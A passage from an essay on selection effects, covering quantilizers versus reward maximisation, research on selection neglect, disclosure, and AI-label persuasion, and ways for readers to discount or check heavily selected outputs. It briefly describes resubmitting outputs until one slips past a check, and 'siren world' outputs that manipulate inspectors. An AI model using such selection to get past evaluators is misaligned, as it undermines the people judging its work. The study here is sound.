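The quantilizers did better than the reward-maximising systems on all three tasks, as measured by what Carey actually wanted. On the hopping task, the one that learned from the top 1% of attempts also did much better than a system that imitated all the attempts. On the other two tasks, driving a car up a hill and playing pinball, quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation, so selecting on the flawed reward didn't help there.

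Carey also shows that the guarantee holds only when a score can overstate an action's true value by any amount but understate it by a limited amount. If the score can understate true value without limit but overstate it only by a limited amount, the best guarantee comes from either plain imitation or maximising the score. If the score can be wrong without limit in both directions, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

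### Do readers discount when they know?

Most readers don't run the search that produced an output, so they have to correct for it afterwards, and studies suggest that they do this badly. In *Selection Neglect in Mutual Fund Advertisements*, Koehler and Mercer (2009) examined investment companies that run many funds and choose which to advertise. The median performance rank of the advertised funds was between the 79th and 100th percentile. In an experiment, both novice investors and financial professionals responded to advertised results as if nobody had selected them, unless the advertisement made the selection obvious.

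A simple cue about the set the company had chosen from reduced the mistake. Koehler and Mercer conclude that people can understand selection but tend not to think about results they haven't been shown. This suggests that telling readers how many variants were tested on a leaderboard could help.

Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, studied situations like reading a newspaper that prefers stories its audience will agree with. Participants estimated an average from a selected set of numbers, and a substantial share simply averaged the numbers they could see. Enke reports in an earlier version of the work that some participants corrected fully for the selection while many ignored it completely. An average adjustment can therefore hide two very different groups. Telling everyone to discount a little more would make the first group overcorrect and leave the second correcting too little.

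Telling readers about a source's motives can even backfire if the disclosure changes what the source does. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it better. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high, and they exaggerated more when they had to disclose this. The people they advised discounted the advice, but not by enough to make up for the added exaggeration, so their estimates were worse than those of people who weren't told about the conflict of interest.

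Labels on AI-written text have so far had little effect on persuasion. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave about 1,600 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. They told some participants that an AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinion by nearly ten points on average. Most participants believed the labels, but the labels did not significantly affect how much they changed their minds or how accurate they thought the message was.

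Readers may not have failed to discount the message, because the label gave the kind of author but not the number of drafts or what they were selected for. A first draft by an AI model may deserve more trust than a person's fiftieth. A closer test would show everyone the same message, tell one group that it was the first draft and another that it was the most persuasive of 1,000, and compare their reactions with how much trust the message deserves in each case.

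### Discounting, checking and declining to read

A reader who discounts lowers her estimate of an output without investigating it further. This takes almost no effort. It works well when she knows roughly how hard someone selected and how large the evaluators' errors are, but badly when the pool contains a few disastrous outputs. In the marketing example, a reader who discounts correctly will reject the best of 10,000, even though 37% of such winners are ordinary outputs with an average quality of about 3.5.

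An independent check can prevent much of the harm from heavy selection. Suppose a reader's check catches 90% of marketing outputs and wrongly rejects 10% of ordinary ones. If she applies it to each best-of-10,000 winner, the outputs that pass have an average quality of about 2.1, though 16% of them are still marketing outputs. A random pick from the top 1% averages 2.3 without any check, so in this example selecting less works better than selecting hard and checking afterwards, though few readers can choose how much selection takes place.

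A check also stops being independent if the selector can use it. Suppose a company can rewrite and resubmit rejected marketing outputs, and each attempt has an independent 10% chance of slipping past the reader. The chance that at least one of ten attempts gets through is about 65%. The reader should therefore limit resubmissions or change the check. Neither is necessary for a mathematical proof if a reliable program checks every step.

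Declining to read is harder to justify. The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967 that free information can't make a rational person's decisions worse on average, because she can always give it as little weight as it deserves. A real reader may give it too much. In the earlier example of an advocate who keeps the best of his attempts, a passing argument should leave her 77% confident if he made five attempts and 61% if he made 20. Suppose she always ends up at 84%, which is right for a single attempt. If he made five, she is still closer to the right figure than if she had stayed at 50%, but if he made 20 she is further from it and would have done better not to read the argument.

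Declining to read something makes the most sense when the selection was intense, the reader can't check the claims, and she doubts she can undo the effect of reading them. Armstrong's inspectors are in this position, because a siren world would change their idea of what is good while they looked at it. Someone deciding whether to read a newspaper column usually isn't, and if she refuses to read anything that many people liked, she will miss most of the good arguments along with the misleading ones.

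A reader can also ask someone else to list the output's factual claims in plain words, then check the list. This removes the tone, the stories and the confident phrasing, which selection has often improved most. The list doesn't show which facts the writer left out, so she should also ask someone who disagrees with the writer what belongs on it.
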